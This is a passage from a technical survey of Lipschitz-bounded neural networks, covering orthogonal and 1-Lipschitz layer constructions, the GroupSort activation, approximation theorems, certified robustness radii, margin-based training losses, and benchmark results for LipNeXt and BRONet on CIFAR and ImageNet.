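which is zero exactly when the columns are orthogonal and have length 1. In practice, each ordinary training update is followed by a second one, which *Laplacian Networks* (2018) writes as

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\, W W^\top W.$$

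This update changes each singular value $s$ to $s + \beta s(1 - s^2)$, so values below 1 grow and values slightly above 1 shrink. The change is slow. With $\beta = 0.0003$, which Anil and colleagues give as a common choice, a singular value of 0.5 grows by about 0.0001 per update and would need about 8,300 updates to reach 0.99, even if the gradient of the training loss never reduced it.

The penalty is therefore a soft constraint. In experiments on handwritten digits, Anil and colleagues found that the weight matrices were still far from orthogonal, although the penalty had a useful regularising effect. It adds only a couple of matrix products per layer at each update, and no computation after training. Multiplying the norms of the trained matrices still gives a guaranteed bound, but its value is not known in advance.

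A convolution slides a small kernel over an image, so it uses each input value several times. Reshaping the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and constraining that matrix ignores this repetition. For example, a 3×3 kernel whose nine entries are all ⅓ has norm 1 as a row of nine numbers, but it multiplies every value of a uniform image by 3. *Laplacian Networks* compensates by dividing the reshaped matrix by $\sqrt{2k+1}$, where $k$ is the kernel size. For $k = 3$ that is about 2.65, which is slightly too little for this kernel. Dividing by $k$ is always enough for a $k \times k$ kernel that moves one pixel at a time.

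### Mapping free parameters to admissible matrices

In the second family, the optimiser adjusts unconstrained parameters $\theta$, and the network computes with $W = \Phi(\theta)$. The map $\Phi$ is chosen so that every $\theta$ gives an admissible layer, so the constraint always holds. Training requires evaluating $\Phi$ and differentiating through it at every step. After training, $W$ can usually be computed once and stored, so the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

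**Spectral normalisation.** *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) divides each weight matrix $W$ by its spectral norm. It estimates the norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $W^\top W$ until the direction that $W$ stretches most dominates. This takes little compute, but the estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early leaves the layer's constant slightly above 1. Gouk and colleagues object that, for convolutions, Miyato and colleagues used the norm of the reshaped kernel, which can be far from the norm of the convolution itself, and they instead run the power method with the convolution and its transpose. Their method needs only one vector rather than a batch of images, and it automatically accounts for padding and stride.

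Spectral normalisation controls only the largest singular value of each weight matrix. Suppose ten layers each keep one direction at full length and halve another. The product bound is 1, but a change along the second direction shrinks to about a thousandth of its size. Gradients pass back through the same matrices, so they can shrink too, which makes training harder. *LipSSD* (2026), which builds a Lipschitz-bounded object detector, keeps all the singular values close to 1 for this reason.

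**Björck iteration.** Anil and colleagues use an algorithm from 1971 that finds the closest orthonormal matrix. Its simplest form repeats

$$A_{k+1} = A_k\left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}(I - A_k^\top A_k)\right).$$

If $A_k = U \Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, each step leaves $U$ and $V$ unchanged and replaces every singular value $s$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}s(3 - s^2)$. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999. One step is the same as the Parseval update with $\beta = 0.5$, which is over a thousand times the usual setting.

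Very small singular values take longer to reach 1, since each iteration can multiply them by at most 1.5. A value of 0.01 takes ten iterations to pass 0.5, but after 15 it agrees with 1 to six decimal places. Anil and colleagues found two or three iterations per training step enough, and used 15 or more at the end of training.

The iteration can diverge if a singular value starts out too large, so dividing the matrix by an upper bound on its norm first is safest. This puts every singular value $s$ between 0 and 1, where the formula never gives a value above 1. The layer therefore stays 1-Lipschitz however early the iteration stops, although stopping early can leave some singular values further below 1. The iteration takes more computation than spectral normalisation because it multiplies whole matrices. In Anil and colleagues' timings, three iterations on a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix took 0.059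 seconds. A version that works with one vector at a time took 0.0011 seconds, but its computation triples with each iteration, and at ten iterations it was far slower than the original.

**Cayley and exponential maps.** Both maps start from $A = \theta - \theta^\top$, a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign. The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential each turn such a matrix into an orthogonal one:

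$$(I - A)(I + A)^{-1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \dots$$

For a 2×2 matrix with off-diagonal entries $a$ and $-a$, the exponential and the Cayley transform both give rotations. The exponential rotates the plane by an angle $a$, and the Cayley transform by $2\arctan a$, which is always smaller than 180 degrees in magnitude. The Cayley transform requires a matrix inverse, and the exponential requires a series that must be truncated.

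The Cayley transform extends to convolutions through the Fourier transform. A convolution that wraps around the edges of the image, with $c$ channels in and out, multiplies the $c$ numbers at each spatial frequency by a separate $c \times c$ complex matrix. The layer is 1-Lipschitz exactly when none of these matrices has a norm above 1. In the uniform kernel above, the factor of 3 appears at frequency zero. Applying the Cayley transform to each matrix therefore makes the layer 1-Lipschitz. The layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse on every input, even after training, because the equivalent kernel would be as large as the image.

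The exponential version, skew orthogonal convolution, avoids Fourier transforms by replacing the powers of $A$ with repeated convolutions. Its original form recomputes the series for every input, so it also slows the trained network. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of such layers, instead computes the kernel once per update and cuts the series from six terms to three or four.

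**Orthogonal kernels built directly.** *LipSSD* mostly uses reshaped kernel orthogonalisation, which applies Björck iteration to the reshaped kernel and then rescales it because the convolution uses each input value repeatedly. The resulting convolution is 1-Lipschitz but generally not orthogonal. BCOP composes small orthogonal pieces into a larger kernel, which makes the convolution exactly orthogonal, but it works only when the kernel moves one pixel at a time. Boissin and colleagues' adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) combines the two methods and handles larger steps, gaps between the kernel's entries, and separate groups of channels. Because AOC produces an ordinary kernel, the convolution itself runs at normal speed. Training on ImageNet, a standard set of over a million photographs, took at most 13% longer than with unconstrained convolutions.

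**Almost-orthogonal layers.** Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale the columns of $\theta$ and do nothing else:

$$W = \theta D^{-1/2}, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j \big|(\theta^\top \theta)_{ij}\big|.$$

The guarantee holds because $W^\top W$ has the same eigenvalues as $D^{-1}\theta^\top\theta$, and the absolute values in each row of that matrix add up to 1, so no eigenvalue can exceed 1. The formula gives each column of $\theta$ length 1 if the columns are orthogonal, and shrinks them further if they overlap. For example, it divides the columns $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ by $\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{3}$, and the resulting singular values are 1 and 0.41. The method needs no inverse or iteration and works for both dense and convolutional layers. It does not force the matrices to be orthogonal, but Prach and Lampert report that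 the learned ones end up close to orthogonal.

**Residual layers.** The bound $1 + \text{Lip}(g)$ assumes nothing about $g$, and a suitable $g$ does much better. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

$$x \mapsto x - \tau W^\top \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le \frac{2}{\|W\|^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is non-decreasing and 1-Lipschitz, as ReLU is. The layer's derivative is $I - \tau W^\top S W$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of $\sigma$, all between 0 and 1. This is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between $1 - \tau\|W\|^2$ and 1. The limit on $\tau$ keeps them between $-1$ and 1, so the layer can't stretch anything. With a single input, $W = 1$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 2$, the layer computes $x - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$. The general residual bound for this layer is 3, while the new argument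 gives 1, the true constant.

Convex potential layers set $\tau$ to its largest allowed value, which requires an estimate of $\|W\|$. The SLL layer from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) replaces $\tau$ with a separate scale for each hidden unit, computed much as in almost-orthogonal layers. Both layers work with convolutions in place of $W$ and $W^\top$.

### Keeping the optimiser on the orthogonal matrices

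One can also drop $\Phi$ and store an orthogonal matrix directly. The difficulty is that the orthogonal matrices form a curved surface among all matrices, so an ordinary gradient step leaves it. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ and $\alpha$ the step size, a step that stays on the surface is

$$W \leftarrow W \exp(-\alpha A), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(W^\top G - G^\top W).$$

Since $A$ is skew-symmetric, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with $W$.

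*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) made the matrix exponential practical for large networks. These networks train with small steps, so the matrix inside the exponential is small and a few terms of the series are enough. *LipNeXt* stops after the square term when the matrix's norm is below 0.05 and uses more terms for larger steps. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update and none in the forward pass.

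Cutting off the series leaves the matrices only approximately orthogonal between corrections. Stopping after the square term pushes singular values above 1 by at most about two parts in ten million per step. These errors accumulate, so Hu and colleagues compute a singular value decomposition at the end of each epoch and reset every singular value to 1. Anyone relying on the bound should use the corrected matrices.

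Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update that acts directly on a convolution's kernel. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by not using learned convolutions. Their network mixes channels with orthogonal matrices and shifts some channels one pixel left, right, up or down, wrapping around at the edges. This only rearranges numbers, so it preserves lengths exactly.

A theorem in the same paper explains the choice of shifts. A convolution with one channel and wrap-around edges preserves lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. To preserve lengths, the kernel must be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. If it had two or more non-zero entries, one could shift a copy so that its first non-zero entry, in reading order, lay on the original's last. On an image large enough for the kernel, these would be the only non-zero entries to overlap, so the two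 kernels would not be orthogonal. Kernels that mix channels are less restricted, and BCOP uses this freedom. With shifts, Hu and colleagues trained networks of one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz-bounded systems had at most 32 million.

### Why ReLU loses slope and sorting does not

Orthogonal matrices alone do not make the bound tight, because the activation function can also shrink the gradient. Anil and colleagues studied networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and activations that act on each unit separately, never decrease and are 1-Lipschitz. They proved that such a network is linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere.

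The proof works backwards from the output. No layer can lengthen the gradient, and it has length 1 when it reaches the input, so no layer can have shortened it either. Let $w_i$ be the weights of the last layer and $\phi'_i$ the slopes of the activations feeding into it. The gradient has length 1 both before and after it passes back through these activations, so $\sum_i w_i^2 = 1$ and $\sum_i (w_i \phi'_i)^2 = 1$. Subtracting gives

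$$\sum_i w_i^2\left(1 - (\phi'_i)^2\right) = 0.$$

Every slope lies between 0 and 1, so no term can be negative and all of them must be zero. Each unit therefore has either weight zero or a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere. A unit with slope 1 only adds a constant to its input, so the last two layers merge into one linear layer. The same argument then applies to the layer below, and so on down to the input.

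The absolute value has slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at zero and is not linear, so no such ReLU network can represent it. Few practical tasks require a slope of 1 everywhere, but a weaker form of the conflict remains. Anil and colleagues trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits with a Lipschitz limit of 10, and the steepest slope they observed was closer to 8. In the worst case, about 10% of its units were active for every training image and so acted linearly on those images.

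Their remedy is GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. As long as the order of the values stays the same, sorting is a fixed rearrangement, so it preserves the length of the gradient. It is nonlinear because the rearrangement depends on the input. The theorem doesn't apply to GroupSort because each output depends on several units. With groups of two, the activation is called MaxMin and returns the larger value followed by the smaller.

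MaxMin gives the absolute value exactly:

$$|x| = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \end{pmatrix}\, \text{MaxMin}\begin{pmatrix} x/\sqrt2 \\ -x/\sqrt2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sorted pair is $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$, and the last layer maps it to $|x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|$. Both weight matrices have norm 1, so the composition bound is 1, which equals the true Lipschitz constant. The ReLU version of the same function had a bound of 2.

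The benefit grows with the number of inputs. Anil and colleagues set up a problem in which the true Wasserstein distance is 1 and the optimal function is a cone with slope 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, the estimate was 0.51 with ReLU, 0.87 with MaxMin and 1.00 with sorting of the whole layer at once. With 512 inputs and seven layers, the estimates were 0.49, 0.88 and 1.00. However, Anil and colleagues found that full sorting was often harder to train than MaxMin.

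Another of their experiments separates the effect of the activation from the effect of the matrices. They estimated the distance between real handwritten digits and the output of an image generator. Every 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound on this distance, so higher estimates are better.

| | Spectral normalisation | Björck iteration |
|---|---|---|
| **ReLU** | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| **MaxMin** | 1.36 | 2.16 |

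Changing only the activation or only the matrices raised the estimate to about 1.4, and changing both more than doubled it. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) argues for an activation other than MaxMin.

### Which functions a constrained network can approximate

Ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but the usual proofs rely on large weights that would break a Lipschitz bound. Anil and colleagues proved a similar result for MaxMin networks whose weight limits keep them 1-Lipschitz. These networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed, bounded set to within any margin of error at every point.

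The proof requires the set of such networks to contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members, and a network through any two points that a 1-Lipschitz function could pass through. Given a target $f$ and an input $x$, one collects networks that each agree with $f$ at $x$ and at one other point. The minimum of finitely many of these networks agrees with $f$ at $x$ and is nowhere much above $f$. Doing this for finitely many well-spread inputs $x$ and taking the maximum of the results gives a network close to $f$ everywhere.

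One can form the maximum of two networks by running them side by side and sorting their outputs. The choice of norm matters because this stacks their first weight matrices, which can increase the spectral norm. For example, the single-row matrices $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ each have spectral norm 1, but their stack has norm $\sqrt{2}$. The largest absolute row sum of a stack is only the larger of the two matrices' values. The theorem therefore limits the absolute row sums of every matrix after the first to 1. Inputs can still be compared by Euclidean distance, but then each row of the first matrix must have length at most 1.

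Most practical networks use orthogonal matrices instead, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Anil and colleagues left that case open, although in experiments they found no Lipschitz function that such MaxMin networks failed to approximate. They extended the theorem to several outputs only for the infinity-norm. Brau and colleagues overlook this extension when they write that all known results concern a single output.

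Later work under the same row-sum limits shows how large the networks might have to be. Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, proved that MaxMin networks can represent any 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function exactly. For a general 1-Lipschitz function of $d \ge 2$ inputs between 0 and 1, they showed that on the order of $(2\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon)^{d^2}$ units are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$. Leaving out the constant factor, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives 640,000 units with two inputs and about $7 \times 10^{13}$ with three. These are upper limits, so much smaller networks may be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee that a network of practical size will be. Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019), in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, proved that three layers are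 enough in the infinity-norm if the network sorts whole layers. Their experiments suggested that two are too few, but they did not prove it.

Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that ReLU networks with the right residual connections can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, using Euclidean distance. With $W = (-1, 1)/\sqrt2$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 2$, the residual layer above turns a pair $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(\max(x_1, x_2), \min(x_1, x_2))$. This is MaxMin built from ReLU, so the earlier argument from maxima and minima applies here too.

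The theorem has two versions. In the first, width and depth are both unlimited, and the first matrix, which carries the input into the hidden layers, has no norm limit of its own. This version covers only those networks that happen to be 1-Lipschitz as a whole, which doesn't help in constructing one. In practice, people usually limit that matrix to norm 1, and the proof does not show that the restricted networks are still universal approximators. In the second version, every part has an explicit limit and the hidden layers need a width of only $d + 3$. It also needs extra linear maps between the residual layers. Some of these maps can stretch vectors, though the network as a whole is still 1-Lipschitz. Neither version resolves the question that Anil and colleagues left open about MaxMin networks with orthogonal matrices.

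### Choosing a layer

Brau and colleagues decline to rank the constructions, because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget and architecture. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) measured many of them side by side in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*. The table is a starting point, and its suggestions for convolutional networks largely follow Boissin and colleagues.

| Situation | Layer to try first | Main drawback |
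|---|---|---|
| Small dense network | Björck iteration with MaxMin | Several matrix products per training step |
| General convolutional network | AOC | Slightly slower training |
| Convolutions on separate channels, or small kernels | Skew orthogonal convolution | A series to compute at each update |
| Fast training matters most | Almost-orthogonal layer | Some slope may be lost |
| Residual blocks | SLL | Each block must have the prescribed form |
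| Billions of parameters | Optimiser on the orthogonal matrices, with shifts | No learned convolutions |
| Least change to existing code | Spectral normalisation | Small singular values weaken gradients |
| Regularisation without a guarantee | Parseval penalty | Bound not known in advance |

The distance measure has to be chosen before the layer type. All the entries in the table use Euclidean distance. If the application limits the change in each input separately, as when each channel of a sensor has its own tolerance, the absolute row sums of the weight matrices fit better and need less computation. Euclidean layers still give a valid bound, but with $d$ inputs it can be weaker by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

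The rest of the network must obey the bound too. Batch normalisation rescales each unit by its spread over the training data, which removes control of the Lipschitz constant, so Boissin and colleagues subtract the mean but do not rescale. If a block $g$ is 1-Lipschitz, the weighted average $\alpha x + (1 - \alpha) g(x)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, is also 1-Lipschitz and can replace the usual residual sum. A constrained network also needs a suitable training loss, since a small constant alone does not make a classifier robust.

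Each layer is worth testing numerically, even one with a published proof. Boissin and colleagues compute singular values for small convolutions and check the derivatives of activations at random and optimised inputs. These checks revealed that the original code for the norm-preserving Householder activation lacked a factor of $1/\sqrt2$, so its Lipschitz constant was $\sqrt2$ instead of 1. In a network with ten such activations, the stated bound could be too small by a factor of 32.

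## Training a Lipschitz-bounded classifier and what the bound costs

A classifier usually computes one score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast those scores can change, so the gap between the two highest scores determines how far the input can move before the choice could change.

### From a score gap to a certified radius

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of scores, with Lipschitz bound $L$ in Euclidean distance, and let $y$ be the winning class at $x$. If the input moves by $\delta$, the score vector moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The gap between class $y$ and another class $j$ is the dot product of $F$ with a vector that has 1 in position $y$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the gap changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. The prediction therefore stays the same at every input closer to $x$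 than

$$r(x) = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

This is the certified radius. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a gap of 0.6 gives a radius of $0.6/\sqrt2$, or about 0.42.

For Euclidean distance, the gap between the top two scores is divided by $\sqrt2\,L$ rather than $2L$ because one score cannot fall by $L\|\delta\|$ while the other rises by as much. That would move the score vector by $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$, which is more than the bound allows. In the general formula of Brau and colleagues, the factor $\sqrt2$ becomes 2 for the infinity-norm and 1 when distance is the sum of absolute changes. If a two-class network has a single output $f$ whose sign gives the class, its certified radius is $|f(x)|/L$.

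The radius is a local guarantee derived from a global property. The same $L$ applies to every input, so only the gap has to be recomputed. Since the network already produces the scores, a certificate takes one extra division. It is valid only if $L$ is an upper bound, and some certifying programs have got this wrong.

The bound guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog" with a gap of 0.6, it also labels every image within 0.42 of that photograph "dog". Benchmarks therefore report certified robust accuracy, which counts a test image only if the prediction is right and the certified radius is at least as large as the one the benchmark sets. This figure is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, because the nearest input with a different class may be further away than the certified radius. Attacks give an upper limit. *Globally-Robust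 Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 36/255, its certified robust accuracy was 58.4%, and it classified 69.2% of the test images correctly under attack.

The usual radius for Lipschitz-bounded networks is 36/255, or about 0.14, which allows only very small changes to an image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of this size could alter a single value by 36 steps or every value by about two thirds of a step.

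### Why ordinary training leaves tiny radii

Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz one on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's top two class scores differed by 10.2, but moving the image by about 0.07 closed this gap, an average fall of about 146 per unit of distance. In a 1-Lipschitz network the gap cannot fall faster than 1.41 per unit, and the one they tested had a certified radius of about 0.24.

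Training with the usual loss, cross-entropy, tends to produce steep slopes. Softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, doubling all its scores reduces the loss further without moving the boundary between classes. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, proved that if training drives this loss towards zero, the network's Lipschitz constant goes to infinity. Leino and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for comparison. It classified 85.7% of test images correctly, but its Lipschitz bound was on the order of ten million, and they could not certify any image at 36/255.

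Fixing $L$ at 1 stops the scores from growing, which limits the margins that training can achieve. If the network correctly classifies two images from different classes that are a distance $d$ apart, their certified radii add up to at most $d$, because the certified balls around them cannot overlap. A larger radius for one image may therefore mean a smaller radius, or a wrong answer, for another.

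Cross-entropy on unscaled scores distributes this margin poorly across images. With two classes, a gap of 0.6 gives the correct class a probability of only 0.65, although the certified radius is already three times the usual 0.14. The loss on such an image is still 0.44, so training keeps widening its gap, which leaves less margin for images that the network gets wrong. Multiplying the scores by 10 before softmax raises the probability for the same gap to 0.998, and training then concentrates on the harder images. Béthune and colleagues think the default scale partly explains the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks in earlier work.

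The multiplier controls the trade-off between accuracy and radius. As it grows, the network's accuracy approaches that of an unconstrained network, but images near the boundary stay close to it. As the multiplier shrinks towards zero, training maximises the average margin, with misclassified images counted as having negative margins. Béthune and colleagues proved that a classifier trained in this limit can be barely better than guessing, even when the classes don't overlap. They call the multiplier the temperature, while Brau and colleagues use that word for a number that divides the scores, so "high temperature" has opposite meanings in the two papers.

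### Training for a margin

A loss can also include the radius directly. Let $M$ be the correct class's score minus the best competing score. The hinge loss

$$\max(0,\ \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon - M)$$

falls to zero exactly when the image is classified correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. For a 1-Lipschitz network and $\varepsilon = 36/255$, that takes a gap of 0.20. Prach and Lampert use a smoother version for their almost-orthogonal layers. They subtract an offset from the correct class's score, divide all the scores by a temperature and then apply cross-entropy. With an offset of $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, the loss treats each image as if the worst alteration of size $\varepsilon$ had already happened.

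GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, turns certification into classification by adding an "uncertain" class. Brau and colleagues write its score as

$$F_\bot(x) = \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x) + \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon,$$

which is the highest that the runner-up's score could be, relative to the winner's, after a change of size $\varepsilon$. Suppose the top two scores are 1.0 and 0.4 and $L = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the uncertain class scores 0.82 and the original prediction stands. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it scores 1.11 and wins, as it should, since the certified radius is only 0.42.

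GloRo trains with ordinary cross-entropy and never uses "uncertain" as the correct label. Because $L$ is part of the score, training can reduce the loss by widening the gap or lowering the bound, so the layers need no hard constraint. The program recomputes the product of their norms during training, and the final certificate uses a converged value. On CIFAR-10, the final bound was 15.8 and the true constant was at least 11.0, so the bound was at most 44% too high.

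The uncertain class also makes it possible to require stability around every input without forcing all inputs into a single class. If GloRo uses a radius of $\varepsilon/2$, any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other receive the same class unless at least one is uncertain. Otherwise the point halfway between them would have to belong to both classes.

Leino and colleagues proved that a bound covering only the neighbourhood of one image has no advantage in principle over a global bound for certification, even though it can be much smaller. If some network has a certified radius above $\varepsilon$ at each of a finite set of points, then points with different classes must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. One can then draw a boundary halfway between the classes and use the distance to it as the score. This function has slope 1 everywhere, and its global constant certifies all the same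 points. The proof shows that such a function exists, but training may not produce it.

More recent losses mostly concern which images should get the margin. An earlier method called certificate regularisation rewards a larger margin on every correctly classified image, however large it already is. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, argue that this wastes a limited resource. Their logit annealing loss is

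$$-T\,(1-p)^{\beta} \log p,$$

where $p$ is the correct class's probability after applying an offset and a temperature $T$. The factor $(1-p)^\beta$ reduces the loss on images whose margin is already comfortable. With $\beta = 2$, for instance, it is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.9$.

On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation added and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularisation also raised the variance of the radii by more than a third, while logit annealing raised it by about 9%. The benefit was less clear on CIFAR-10. In a medium-sized network, logit annealing raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 68.9% to 69.7% but lowered it at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%, as one would expect from a loss that stops rewarding large margins.

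### Does the bound itself cost accuracy?

Béthune and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz bound doesn't restrict the decision boundaries a classifier can draw. Dividing all of an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing the class it picks for any input, so its accuracy stays the same. The argument also works layer by layer. With ReLU or MaxMin activations, dividing each weight matrix by its norm and shrinking the biases to match only rescales the output, so limits on the layers' norms don't restrict the boundaries either. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which it could only memorise, and it reached 99.96% accuracy.

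Rescaling does not make a network more robust, though. It divides the gap and the bound by the same number, so the certified radius stays just as small.

Regression is different because the output's value matters, and rescaling changes it. If the true function goes from 0 at $x = 0$ to 3 at $x = 1$, a function with Lipschitz constant 2 can rise by at most 2 over that distance. Its errors at the two points add up to at least 1, so the larger error is at least 0.5, however large the network is.

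Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz-bounded networks have limited capacity. They derive a lower limit on a loss that penalises any margin below a threshold $\tau$, and show that this limit rises as the network's capacity falls. Their bound on capacity depends only on the ratio $L/\tau$, so dividing the Lipschitz constant and the threshold by the same number doesn't change it. The result is therefore about the difficulty of achieving a large margin relative to the slope, which is the same as a large radius. It doesn't contradict the rescaling argument, which is about accuracy alone.

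The best evidence that the radius reduces accuracy more than the bound does comes from LipNeXt, the large network by Hu and colleagues whose optimiser keeps its matrices orthogonal. They trained the same two-billion-parameter design twice on ImageNet, once for a radius of 36/255 and once for a radius of 1. Both versions were 1-Lipschitz, but clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) was 57.0% for the small radius and 41.0% for the large one.

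Even 57% is low, since ordinary networks have scored above 80% on ImageNet for years. Some of this difference must come from the margin required at 36/255. Some may come from the difficulty of training with orthogonal matrices and without standard components such as batch normalisation, but the published comparisons don't separate these causes. On smaller problems the drop in accuracy varies. Leino and colleagues measured clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 85.7% with ordinary training and 77.0% with GloRo, using the same architecture. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the accuracies were 35.9% and 35.5%. Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network by tuning the loss function for accuracy.

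A Lipschitz bound may also help a network generalise. Béthune and colleagues proved that, as the training set grows, the lowest loss a Lipschitz-bounded function can reach on the training data converges to the lowest it can reach on new data. Ordinary networks have no such guarantee. They also bounded the number of training examples needed when the classifier may abstain below a margin $m$. This sample bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, but it grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so it has no practical use for images with thousands of pixel values.

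### LipNeXt and the benchmark results

Each block of LipNeXt adds a learned value for each position in the image, mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel and reverses the mixing. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Removing the shifts reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the blocks could no longer combine information from neighbouring pixels. Shifting every channel reduced it to 79.0%. Hu and colleagues trained the network with EMMA, a loss related to GloRo that adjusts the required margin according to each image's competing classes.

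The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, the network by Lai and colleagues that held most of the previous best results. Neither network used generated training images in this comparison. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy at each radius, and all accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset and network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
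| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet | 68 million | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, BRONet | 75 million | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |

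LipNeXt is much larger than BRONet in every row, but size doesn't explain the whole difference. A 64-million-parameter LipNeXt also beat BRONet at all three radii on CIFAR-10, scoring 71.2%, 59.2% and 45.9%, with almost the same clean accuracy. The older almost-orthogonal network of Prach and Lampert still has the best result at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 without generated data, at 49.0%, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

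At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images, against 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters. Its results kept improving with size, though width helped much more than depth. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. Hu and colleagues published these results in January 2026, and no Lipschitz-bounded network seems to have beaten them since.

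Training images generated by a diffusion model improve accuracy considerably. Lai and colleagues report that four million such images for CIFAR-10 raised the clean accuracy of LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network, from 81.0% to 87.0% and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 69.8% to 78.1%. Without generated images, larger versions of LipNeXt gained clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lost certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting. A 512-million-parameter version trained with them reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

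On ImageNet, training with two million generated images brought BRONet to 40.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. LipNeXt scored half a percentage point higher without generated images, but it has 23 times as many parameters. At this radius, most of LipNeXt's lead is therefore in clean accuracy, where BRONet with generated images reached 52.3%.

The gains from adding training data may be limited. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. LiResNet added four million generated images to the original 50,000, which is more than six doublings, but gained only about eight points. Either the gain per doubling shrinks as the training set grows, or generated images help less than real ones.

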